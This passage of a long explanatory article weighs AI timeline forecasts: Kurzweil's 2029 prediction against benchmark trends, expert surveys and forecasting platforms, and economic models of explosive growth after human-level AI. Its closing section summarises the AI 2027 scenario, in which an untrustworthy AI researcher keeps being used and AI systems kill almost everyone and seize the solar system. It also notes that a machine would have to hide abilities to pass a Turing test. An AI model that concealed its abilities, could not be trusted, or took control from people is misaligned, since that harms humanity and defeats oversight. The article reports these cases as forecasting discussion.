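Neuroscientists did not have the working model of the whole brain that Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s, so Allen was closer to the truth about brain science. But AI developers made rapid progress without one, which made much of this dispute less relevant to the date. They trained neural networks, which are only loosely inspired by the brain, on enormous amounts of text and other data. This was the third of Allen's routes, building something from scratch. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will have predicted the date correctly despite being largely wrong about where the software would come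 from.

### Whether computing power buys intelligence

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient". AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes Moravec's 1978 projection that hardware equal to a brain would be cheap within ten years, and that thinking machines would begin to appear then if software kept pace. In 1988 David Waltz expected human-level hardware in 2017 but thought human-level AI might take another 20 years. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated a singularity in 2021 from hardware trends and a simple model of machines improving their own hardware. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers guessed that human-level AI was more likely than not this century, but he was sceptical of extrapolating from hardware because the algorithms seemed so difficult.

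Faster computers sped up rule-based programs but didn't give them general intelligence. Kurzweil's 2024 book gives the example of the General Problem Solver, a 1959 program that looked for proofs by combining basic rules. With ten rules to choose from at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible combinations. A 1959 computer that performed 100,000 operations per second would need about 32 million years to try them all at one operation each. Kurzweil says a 2023 Google machine could perform 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second, which would cut the time to about four seconds. But rule-based systems also had what he calls a "complexity ceiling", where correcting one mistake could cause several others. Researchers had to switch to a different method, neural networks, which then made good use of far more computing.

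The Google machine is also faster than Kurzweil's highest estimate for a brain, the 10^19 for a detailed simulation. Yet no AI system in 2023 could do everything a person can. Either matching the brain takes more computing than he thought, or speed alone is not enough. The second explanation seems more likely, because AI systems have improved a great deal since then through better training as well as larger computers.

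Some critics accept that machines could think but reject Kurzweil's dates. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he would give rights to machines that argued for them with originality and wit, but that he doesn't share Kurzweil's "technological optimism".

### 2029 against the record to late 2026

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports a horizon of three and a half minutes at a 50 per cent success rate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 214 minutes, though a later correction to METR's method lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March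 2026.

That is at least a 270-fold increase in three years, or a doubling about every four and a half months. On Kurzweil's trend, the price-performance of computing doubles every 16 months, so it improves less than fivefold over the same period. Cheaper hardware therefore explains only a small part of the improvement METR measured. Developers also spent much more on each model and found better ways to train and use it.

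If the horizon kept doubling every four months from 16 hours, it would reach a working month of about 167 hours in spring 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in mid-2028, both before 2029. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the projection covers a range that METR can't yet measure reliably. The tasks also come mostly from software and related technical work, and a model that fails half of them would be a poor substitute for an employee.

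The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and finds that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice the earlier rate. GPT-5 scored 150, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model, OpenAI's newest, a score of 167, which continues the trend since 2024. At that rate, the best model would score about 215 at the end of 2029. The index doesn't define a score for human level, so it is unknown whether 215 would be above or below it.

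People disagree about what such a mark would be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the puzzles, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. OpenAI described the test as saturated, while the foundation said it wasn't claiming that the model was AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also disputed the label, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

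Open-ended work is harder to score, and AI systems look less capable on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, and models have improved since, but the results show how a system can do well on defined tasks and still lack the judgement a researcher needs.

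Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 therefore has at least two versions to judge separately. The version in his bet with Kapor is that a machine will pass as human in text conversation, and by late 2026 it looked likely to come true on time or early. Kurzweil points out that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because solving every mathematics problem instantly would give it away. The other version is that an AI will do everything any human can do, including long projects, unfamiliar jobs and perhaps physical work. METR's and Epoch's trends make this version more plausible than it looked in 2005, but neither measures most of those things.

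### The far end of the trend

Computing power can't grow forever, and physics sets a limit on how fast a given amount of matter can compute. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated it in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the *Nature* paper that Future Timeline cites for its 2220 entry. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs a time of at least πħ/(2E) to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. If each change counts as one operation, the maximum rate is 2E/(πħ). Mass is also energy, so a computer of mass m that uses all of it has a limit of

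2mc² / (πħ)

operations per second. One kilogram contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives 5.4 × 10^50.

Future Timeline counts 33 orders of magnitude, or about 110 doublings, between a 2018 supercomputer and this limit. However, the site compares a machine of many tonnes with a single kilogram, which understates the gap. If the supercomputer weighed 100 tonnes, or 100,000 kilograms, a comparison per kilogram would add five orders of magnitude, or about 17 doublings. The last column includes these 17 doublings.

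| Doubling time | Years for 110 doublings | Limit reached, from 2018 | Limit reached, per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 165 | About 2180 | About 2210 |
| 2 years | 220 | About 2240 | About 2270 |
| 3 years | 330 | About 2350 | About 2400 |

The site's date of 2220 falls inside this range, but the range is almost two centuries wide even if the doubling never stops. Kurzweil expected much faster progress, predicting in his 2005 book that $1,000 would buy 10^42 calculations per second by 2080, a speed he considered possible for a one-kilogram computer that stays cool. With a steady 16-month doubling from his 2005 starting point, $1,000 would not buy that speed until around 2150.

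In Lloyd's limiting case, the kilogram of matter would have to turn entirely into radiation and energetic particles, held in about one litre, to use all its energy for computing. Radiation that dense has a temperature of roughly 600 million kelvin, and the energy inside equals about 21 megatons of TNT. Kurzweil compares the conversion to a thermonuclear explosion and remarks that the computer would need "careful packaging". Future Timeline makes the same comparison in its 2220 entry, where superintelligent machines solve the heat problem with "new physics".

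## Expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Kurzweil's dates are one person's reading of a trend, whereas surveys gather dates from hundreds or thousands of people who work on AI. Future Timeline cites one such survey in support of its 2045 entry. AI Impacts runs the best-known series. In its latest survey, researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098, so the expert forecast depends on which question is asked.

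### How a survey produces a date

For its 2023 and 2024 surveys, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had recently published in five leading conferences and one leading journal. Katja Grace, who leads the project, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that it wouldn't mainly attract people worried about the dangers. AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each, and 15 per cent of the researchers it wrote to took part.

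The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines only have to be feasible, not in use. Respondents also have to assume that science continues without major disruption, but other people usually omit this condition when they quote the date.

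AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two question forms, which they keep throughout the survey. Some estimate the year by which an event reaches a given probability, for example a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of HLMI, while others estimate the probability of the event within a stated number of years.

Either form yields three pairs of a year and a probability for each person. Analysts fit a curve through each person's three points to show how the probability rises over time, then combine the curves, as AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* explains. The headline date is the year when the combined curve reaches 50 per cent. News reports often call it the median, but it need not match the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90, 40 and 20 per cent. Averaging their curves gives 50 per cent in 2042,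 so that becomes the headline date, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later.

### The AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the HLMI dates from all four surveys.

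| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2116 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 2016 figure for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives a median answer of 100 years. This is a plain median, so it isn't strictly comparable with the later figures in that column.

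The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* described the timeline as about eight years shorter, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. In the 2023 survey, the date moved 12 years earlier. The release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also widened its pool from two venues to six in 2023, so some of the shift could reflect new respondents rather than changed minds. The five-year move from 2023 to 2024 is better evidence that opinion was still shifting, since the six venues stayed the same.

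An older survey does not fit a steady trend towards earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported answers that four groups of experts gave in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The even-chance estimate is earlier than AI Impacts' 2016 result and close to its 2023 and 2024 results. Because Müller and Bostrom asked different people different questions, the surveys can't show how much opinion changed between them.

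The surveyed researchers also saw some chance of HLMI arriving well before their 50 per cent date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports a combined forecast with a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is much earlier than the researchers' 50 per cent date, but in their combined forecast the chance of HLMI by then was somewhat above 10 per cent.

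AI Impacts published the latest answers 21 months after collecting them. Respondents had answered eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5, and long before METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The trend since 2022 suggests that a new survey in the autumn of 2026 would have produced an earlier date than 2042, though the next result is hard to predict from such a short series.

### Why jobs come decades after tasks

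High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour means that they can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, but in 2022 experts forecast it 105 years later. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024.

The wording of the questions must account for most of the gap. AI Impacts assigns its questions to respondents at random, so the groups that answer different questions should be alike. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large, although they think the definitions and the way they asked the questions play a part.

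One plausible reason is that "every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs. A researcher who pictures a nurse or a plumber may notice more obstacles, such as physical dexterity or customers who want to deal with a person. If so, the later date is the more careful one. But respondents may also be forecasting adoption, such as when employers will actually replace the last nurse, even though AI Impacts asked only about feasibility.

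Both explanations are guesses. Whichever is right, the headline figure of 2042 comes only from the answers about tasks. In 2022 AI Impacts admitted that leaving out the answers about occupations biased its headline figure, and in a later article on analysing the surveys it argued for a single estimate that combines both. Such an estimate would fall somewhere between 2042 and 2098. Popular accounts that quote only 2042 leave out the answers about occupations, which gave the later date.

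Framing can have even larger effects on estimates of rare events. Karger and colleagues (2023) first showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of human extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who saw the usual question. Discussing this experiment in the FAQ, Grace doubts that the effect would be so large elsewhere and says nobody knows which version gives better answers. Respondents asked for dates may also lack a settled forecast, and some probably form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

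### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

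FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The panellists first gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median was 80 per cent among both experts and superforecasters. They then gave a date, assuming this happens. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

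The experts' answers imply an even chance of AGI by about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the headline date of 2050. The 50 per cent chance by 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The chance of that is 80 per cent, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40 per cent. For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, the conditional chance has to be 62.5 per cent, which is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two separate answers.

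The forecast is also about a panel's vote. People may disagree for years about whether a system counts as AGI, so the panel might not agree until well after the system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses votes because some questions have no obvious referee, but votes can cause confusion. In an earlier round, FRI asked what share of panellists would say that AI in 2030 most closely resembles a scenario of rapid progress, and the average expert's answer was 23 per cent. Commenters on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* noted that the institute's report had presented this figure as a plain probability, and FRI corrected it. The difference matters because an expert who is sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario is also sure that it won't win a majority.

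The panel's short-range forecasts give some idea of how well it predicts fast progress. Before the survey opened, the best AI model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success, on METR's measure. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the task length at 80 per cent success doubles every four and a half months, as the length at 50 per cent success has done since 2023, it will reach eight hours around the end of 2026.

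Panellists could accept all this and still keep 2050 as their forecast for AGI, because long software tasks are only a small part of FRI's definition. Judging by the numbers, though, they seem to have been slow to adjust to the measured trend. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same over 18 months of forecasts, with superforecasters further behind than AI experts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was slower than in their own faster scenario, at about 65 per cent of its pace, later revised to 75.

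### Platforms, polls and the choice of respondents

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people choose which questions to answer and can revise their forecasts as news comes in. This avoids the long delay between a survey's fieldwork and its publication, but the forecasters select themselves and may know little about AI. Forecasts also depend heavily on the event being predicted. Metaculus users gave an 85 per cent chance that a machine would pass Kurzweil's Turing test before 2030, while the answers of FRI's experts imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The two forecasts are compatible because passing as human in a text conversation is far easier than outperforming the best professionals in every office job.

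The news site Cybernews ran a much smaller poll than the AI Impacts surveys. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 103 researchers answered it online in early October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. On that definition, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected it between about 2029 and 2031.

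Of the same respondents, 52.4 per cent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66 per cent thought AGI existed already or would come within five years, at least 18 per cent held both views. Some may expect the breakthrough soon, and those who think AGI is already here may believe the breakthrough has already happened. Others may not have compared their two answers.

| Source | What counts as success | Who answered | When | Date |
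|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Authors at six AI venues | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Authors at six AI venues | December 2024 | 2098 |
| FRI, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | AI scientists, economists and others | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
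| FRI, superforecasters | The same | People with strong forecasting records | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Cybernews | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 103 researchers | October 2026 | 2029–2031 |
| Metaculus | A machine passes the demanding Turing test | 525 users of the site | Late 2025 | 85% chance before 2030 |

Definitions don't explain every difference in the table. AI Impacts' date for HLMI is earlier than FRI's date for AGI, even though HLMI includes physical work and FRI's AGI doesn't. AI Impacts' respondents also answered more than a year before FRI's panel and had seen less progress, which should have made their date later. Parts of FRI's definition are stricter, because the system must be on sale and must beat top professionals. Requiring a majority vote may also add some years. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences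 in the respondents and the question wording, and separating these would require asking both groups the same question.

Survey results depend on who answers, because opinions differ between parts of the field. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies building the most advanced systems. These companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its survey sample, so their staff are probably underrepresented. AI Impacts also had a low response rate for its 2024 sample, with 2,052 responses from 19,874 invited addresses, or about 10 per cent, before it removed people it had invited by mistake.

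Missing company researchers probably make the AI Impacts date later. Grace also reports that in 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI earlier, which probably has the same effect. Another bias could make the date earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field, since optimism is a reason to enter it. Nobody has measured the net effect of these biases, but they would have to be very large to explain a gap like the 56 years between tasks and occupations.

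Surveys are best at showing how widely informed people disagree. According to the same review, members of FRI's panel estimated in 2025 the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. Grace concludes that when researchers' forecasts are this far apart, most of them must be wrong by a wide margin, whatever happens. Their combined forecast could still be good, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but only if the researchers don't share the same mistake. Working on AI gives them detailed knowledge of current systems but little practice at predicting when a machine that doesn't yet exist will be built.

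### What respondents expect after human-level AI

Researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey were unsure that superintelligence would follow human-level AI almost at once, as it does in the usual popular timeline. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that their median estimate of the chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically after high-level machine intelligence was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within 30 years. The survey also covered the "intelligence explosion" argument, in which machines that can do AI research improve themselves faster and faster. Half the respondents thought the argument was unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29 per cent thought it was likely.

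These answers are ten years old, and the question has become less hypothetical now that AI systems help with AI research. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though some may have thought an intelligence explosion unlikely. In the Cybernews poll, 5.9 per cent thought superintelligence already existed, about a quarter of the share who thought AGI did. Another 20.6 per cent expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 12.7 per cent thought it might take more than 25.

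FRI also asked about the size of AI's effects using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. In spring 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35 per cent chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24 per cent for level 9 and 11 per cent for level 10. Among panellists who had also answered in summer 2025, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

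Kurzweil's singularity would presumably belong at level 10. The experts' 11 per cent is for 2040, five years before his date, so it doesn't directly contradict him, but it shows that most of them expect an impact closer to that of electricity by then. FRI's question about AGI ends at 2100, and AI Impacts' dates are for tasks and jobs. A timeline can cite these medians for human-level AI, but not for a Dyson swarm or a civilisation of Type I or beyond.

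## Models of economic growth after human-level AI

The dates of asteroid mines and solar collectors around the Sun depend on both when human-level AI arrives and how fast the economy grows afterwards. If energy use grows by 3 per cent a year, a Type II civilisation is about 990 years away, so timelines with an earlier date require much faster economic growth once machines can do people's work. Economists have modelled that possibility since the 1990s. They and other researchers have estimated doubling times for the world economy ranging from a few years down to a week, compared with about 15 years in the recent past.

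### What changes when machines replace workers

In a standard growth model, a country's output Y depends on its labour L, its capital K (machines, buildings and equipment) and its level of technology A:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

If the country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only 23 per cent (2^0.3 is 1.23), because there aren't enough people to run the new machines. If it doubles both, output doubles. A country can turn this year's output into more machines but not into more adults, so its long-run growth depends on population and new ideas.

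Machines that can do every job remove this limit. Factories can then produce the workers too, and the model becomes

Y = AK

where K includes AI systems and robots. Suppose $100 of machines produces $220 of goods a year. The owners reinvest half of that, or $110, and $10 of the old machines wears out. After a year there are $200 of machines, and the stock keeps doubling every year. If it starts at one per cent of the size of the existing economy, it catches up in less than seven years, and after ten years it is 1,024 times its original size.

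The result depends heavily on the assumption that $100 of capital yields $220 of output a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the US capital stock at $70 trillion. US output was then roughly $28 trillion a year, so $100 of capital went with about $40 of output, and that included the contribution of 165 million people's labour. With $40 in place of $220 in the example, the stock would grow by 10 per cent a year and double in about seven years. That would be extraordinary by today's standards, but far slower than annual doubling.

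The economist Robin Hanson thinks the higher figure is realistic. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he argues that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, and that growth is slow only because nobody can produce workers that fast. With machines in place of almost all workers, he considers it plausible that the economy could double every month or so. However, the whole economy may grow more slowly than its factories, because much of the capital stock consists of houses, roads and power stations, which take longer to pay for themselves than machine tools.

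### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000) had earlier reached a similar growth rate from historical data. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the early figures come from population estimates, on the assumption that people lived close to subsistence. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, fit the data well.

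| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

Each mode grew more than 100 times as fast as the one before. If a fourth mode brought a similar jump, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the transition would first become noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

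The method gives a much less certain date for the transition. If industry lasted as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson gets 2072 by comparing industry with the growth of animal brains before humans, and a different way of counting doublings gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

The next doubling time is also less certain than the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks suggests. Hanson fitted a second model, a plain sum of four exponentials, and its average error was almost the same (1.8 per cent against 1.7). In that model, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. He also tested how well both models predicted later growth from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold in the following century. The second model predicted 35-fold growth, and the one he prefers predicted 22-fold.

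Hanson's preferred model also implies that growth should by now be speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, but Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy finds that growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson used the observed doubling time of 15 years and expected growth to speed up 60 to 250 times. He gave the new doubling time as "a week to a month", but dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives between three weeks and three months.

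The pattern rests on only two or three past transitions, so it could easily be a coincidence. Hanson wrote in a December 2000 revision that it "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century. His economic argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the pattern. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so an invention that replaces labour affects the whole economy, whereas one that improves mining or transport affects a few per cent of it. Making machine workers also takes less time than raising and educating people, and computing gets cheaper over time. Hanson points out that this requires only that machines can do most mental tasks as well as people, not that they become more intelligent after that.

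### The case for explosive growth

Economists who study this question usually define explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, enough to double it within about 2.6 years. Davidson's report describes a feedback loop that might cause such growth. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth accelerated. The loop broke after about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because people could spend extra output on more AI systems that do research. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 per cent, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

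Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100. Their first argument uses a model in which output is A × K^β, where A is productivity and K is physical inputs. If doubling every physical input doubles output, β is 1. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and the model uses an estimate that a one per cent rise in research effort eventually raises US productivity by only about 0.32 per cent. Growth accelerates if β + 0.32 is more than 1. This leaves considerable room for error, since β only has to be above 0.68.

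Their second argument is that cheap enough AI workers could produce rapid growth even without new ideas. They take 10^15 operations per second as the best guess for a human brain, so an AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices. An economy that invested 20 per cent of its output in AI workers and other capital would then grow by about 30 per cent a year. With Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 operations per second, a worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that fast. But Erdil and Besiroglu report that the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years. At that rate it would fall tenfold in about eight years, so even with Kurzweil's figure, a worker would cost about $15,000 by the early 2030s.

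This calculation assumes that software as efficient as the brain already exists. It also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, when an industrial robot cost around $100,000, and the rise in chip prices if everyone wanted AI workers at once. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the number of people who work in the United States.

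Epoch AI built a larger model, *GATE* (2025), so that users can vary such assumptions. It combines a model of how computing power produces better AI, a model of which tasks AI can then automate, and a growth model in which people choose how much to invest. It includes adjustment costs, so investors can't turn a year's output into chip factories without losses. Anyone can change the parameters in an online version. Because the dates GATE produces depend on these settings, a timeline that cites one should also give the settings used.

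### Tasks that resist automation

The most common economic objection is that a few tasks that are hard to speed up could hold back everything else. If AI designs a drug in a minute but the clinical trial still takes five years, patients wait about five years. Economists call this a Baumol effect. As automated work becomes cheap and plentiful, the remaining human work makes up a growing share of costs and limits how fast the economy can grow.

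Erdil and Besiroglu tested how strong the effect would have to be. In their model, AI does all but a fraction f of tasks, and people move to the tasks that remain. Output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage in one task holds up the others. Studies of how easily machines can replace workers suggest a value between −1.2 and −0.14. The table uses −1.

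| Share of tasks AI can't do | Total rise in output | Yearly growth over 10 years | Yearly growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 15% | 7% |
| 25% | 16-fold | 32% | 15% |
| 10% | 100-fold | 58% | 26% |

Growth can pass the 30 per cent threshold even if people still do a quarter of all tasks, but only if automation takes a decade or less. Over two decades, even 90 per cent automation isn't enough. The model also overstates the gain because it assumes unlimited machine labour for automated tasks. If AI supplied only nine times the original input to each task, output could rise no more than tenfold. The objection is therefore strong against permanent growth at these rates but weaker against a ten-year burst, which could still pay for a large space industry.

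### From software to an industrial explosion

Researchers at Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI, call rapid growth in factories and robots an industrial explosion. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, divides it into three phases. In the first, AI systems tell human workers what to build and how. In the second, robots and factories can copy themselves without people, and in the third, machines assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case that the economy could double every week, and the limits natural resources would impose.

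In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed the physicist Damon Binder, who estimates that the economy could double about once a year after human-level AI, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He used input-output tables, which government statisticians compile to record what each industry buys from every other. For instance, a steelmaker's purchases of ore, power and machinery show how much of other industries' output another tonne of steel needs. Binder removed the cost of labour and calculated how fast the whole system could reproduce itself.

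| Growth rate | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| World economy in recent decades (Hanson) | 15 years | 150 years |
| Threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| Free labour, existing industries (Binder) | About 1 year | 10 years |
| Factories that make their own workers (Hanson) | About 1 month | 10 months |
| Fastest case (Davidson and MacAskill) | 1 week | 10 weeks |

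If AI could do every task by 2042, the date from the AI Impacts survey, and the economy immediately began doubling every year, it would be 1,000 times larger in 2052. If it instead grew at the threshold rate for explosive growth, it would reach that size in 2068. Nine doublings would be enough to reach Type I on the Kardashev scale if energy use grew at the same rate as output.

The economy couldn't start doubling immediately, though. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years, averaged over all types, and can't rise far above its current trend until new factories open. Humanoid robots also need high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement. The supply of these gears caps humanoid production at about 500,000 a year, around 30 times current output. Epoch expects the cap to rise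 as suppliers respond to demand. Even if it didn't, production would take 15 years to reach it at the average pace, though humanoid production may well grow faster.

Energy, land and raw materials are harder to multiply than manufactured parts such as gears. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such inputs could stop growth before it becomes explosive, but say critics rarely calculate where the limit is. Binder argues that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier, although thermodynamics does limit how fast physical industry can grow. Binder's method uses input-output tables, which describe industries at their present size and can't show how a 1,000-fold expansion would change the cost of copper. The method is therefore better evidence for the first few doublings than for the tenth.

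The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, since the tables contain no information on whether labour will ever be free.

### The AI 2027 scenario

Economists' models rarely include calendar dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates in a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text to make it more readable.

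In *AI 2027*, AI agents automate most of OpenBrain's research by the middle of 2027, and algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would with people alone. The company then develops Agent-4, an AI researcher better than any human, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

The story has two endings, and space industry begins early in both. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that it can't be trusted. AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030, and by 2035 their robots have launched trillions of tons of material to form rings of satellites around the Sun. Future Timeline dates work on a Dyson sphere more than a thousand years later. In the "slowdown" ending, the developers switch to a safer design, and people begin to settle the solar system around 2030. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), praises the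 scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic one, because the slowdown ending needs "wildly optimistic miracles".

Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. The story's schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, but his median had moved to 2028 by the time they published.

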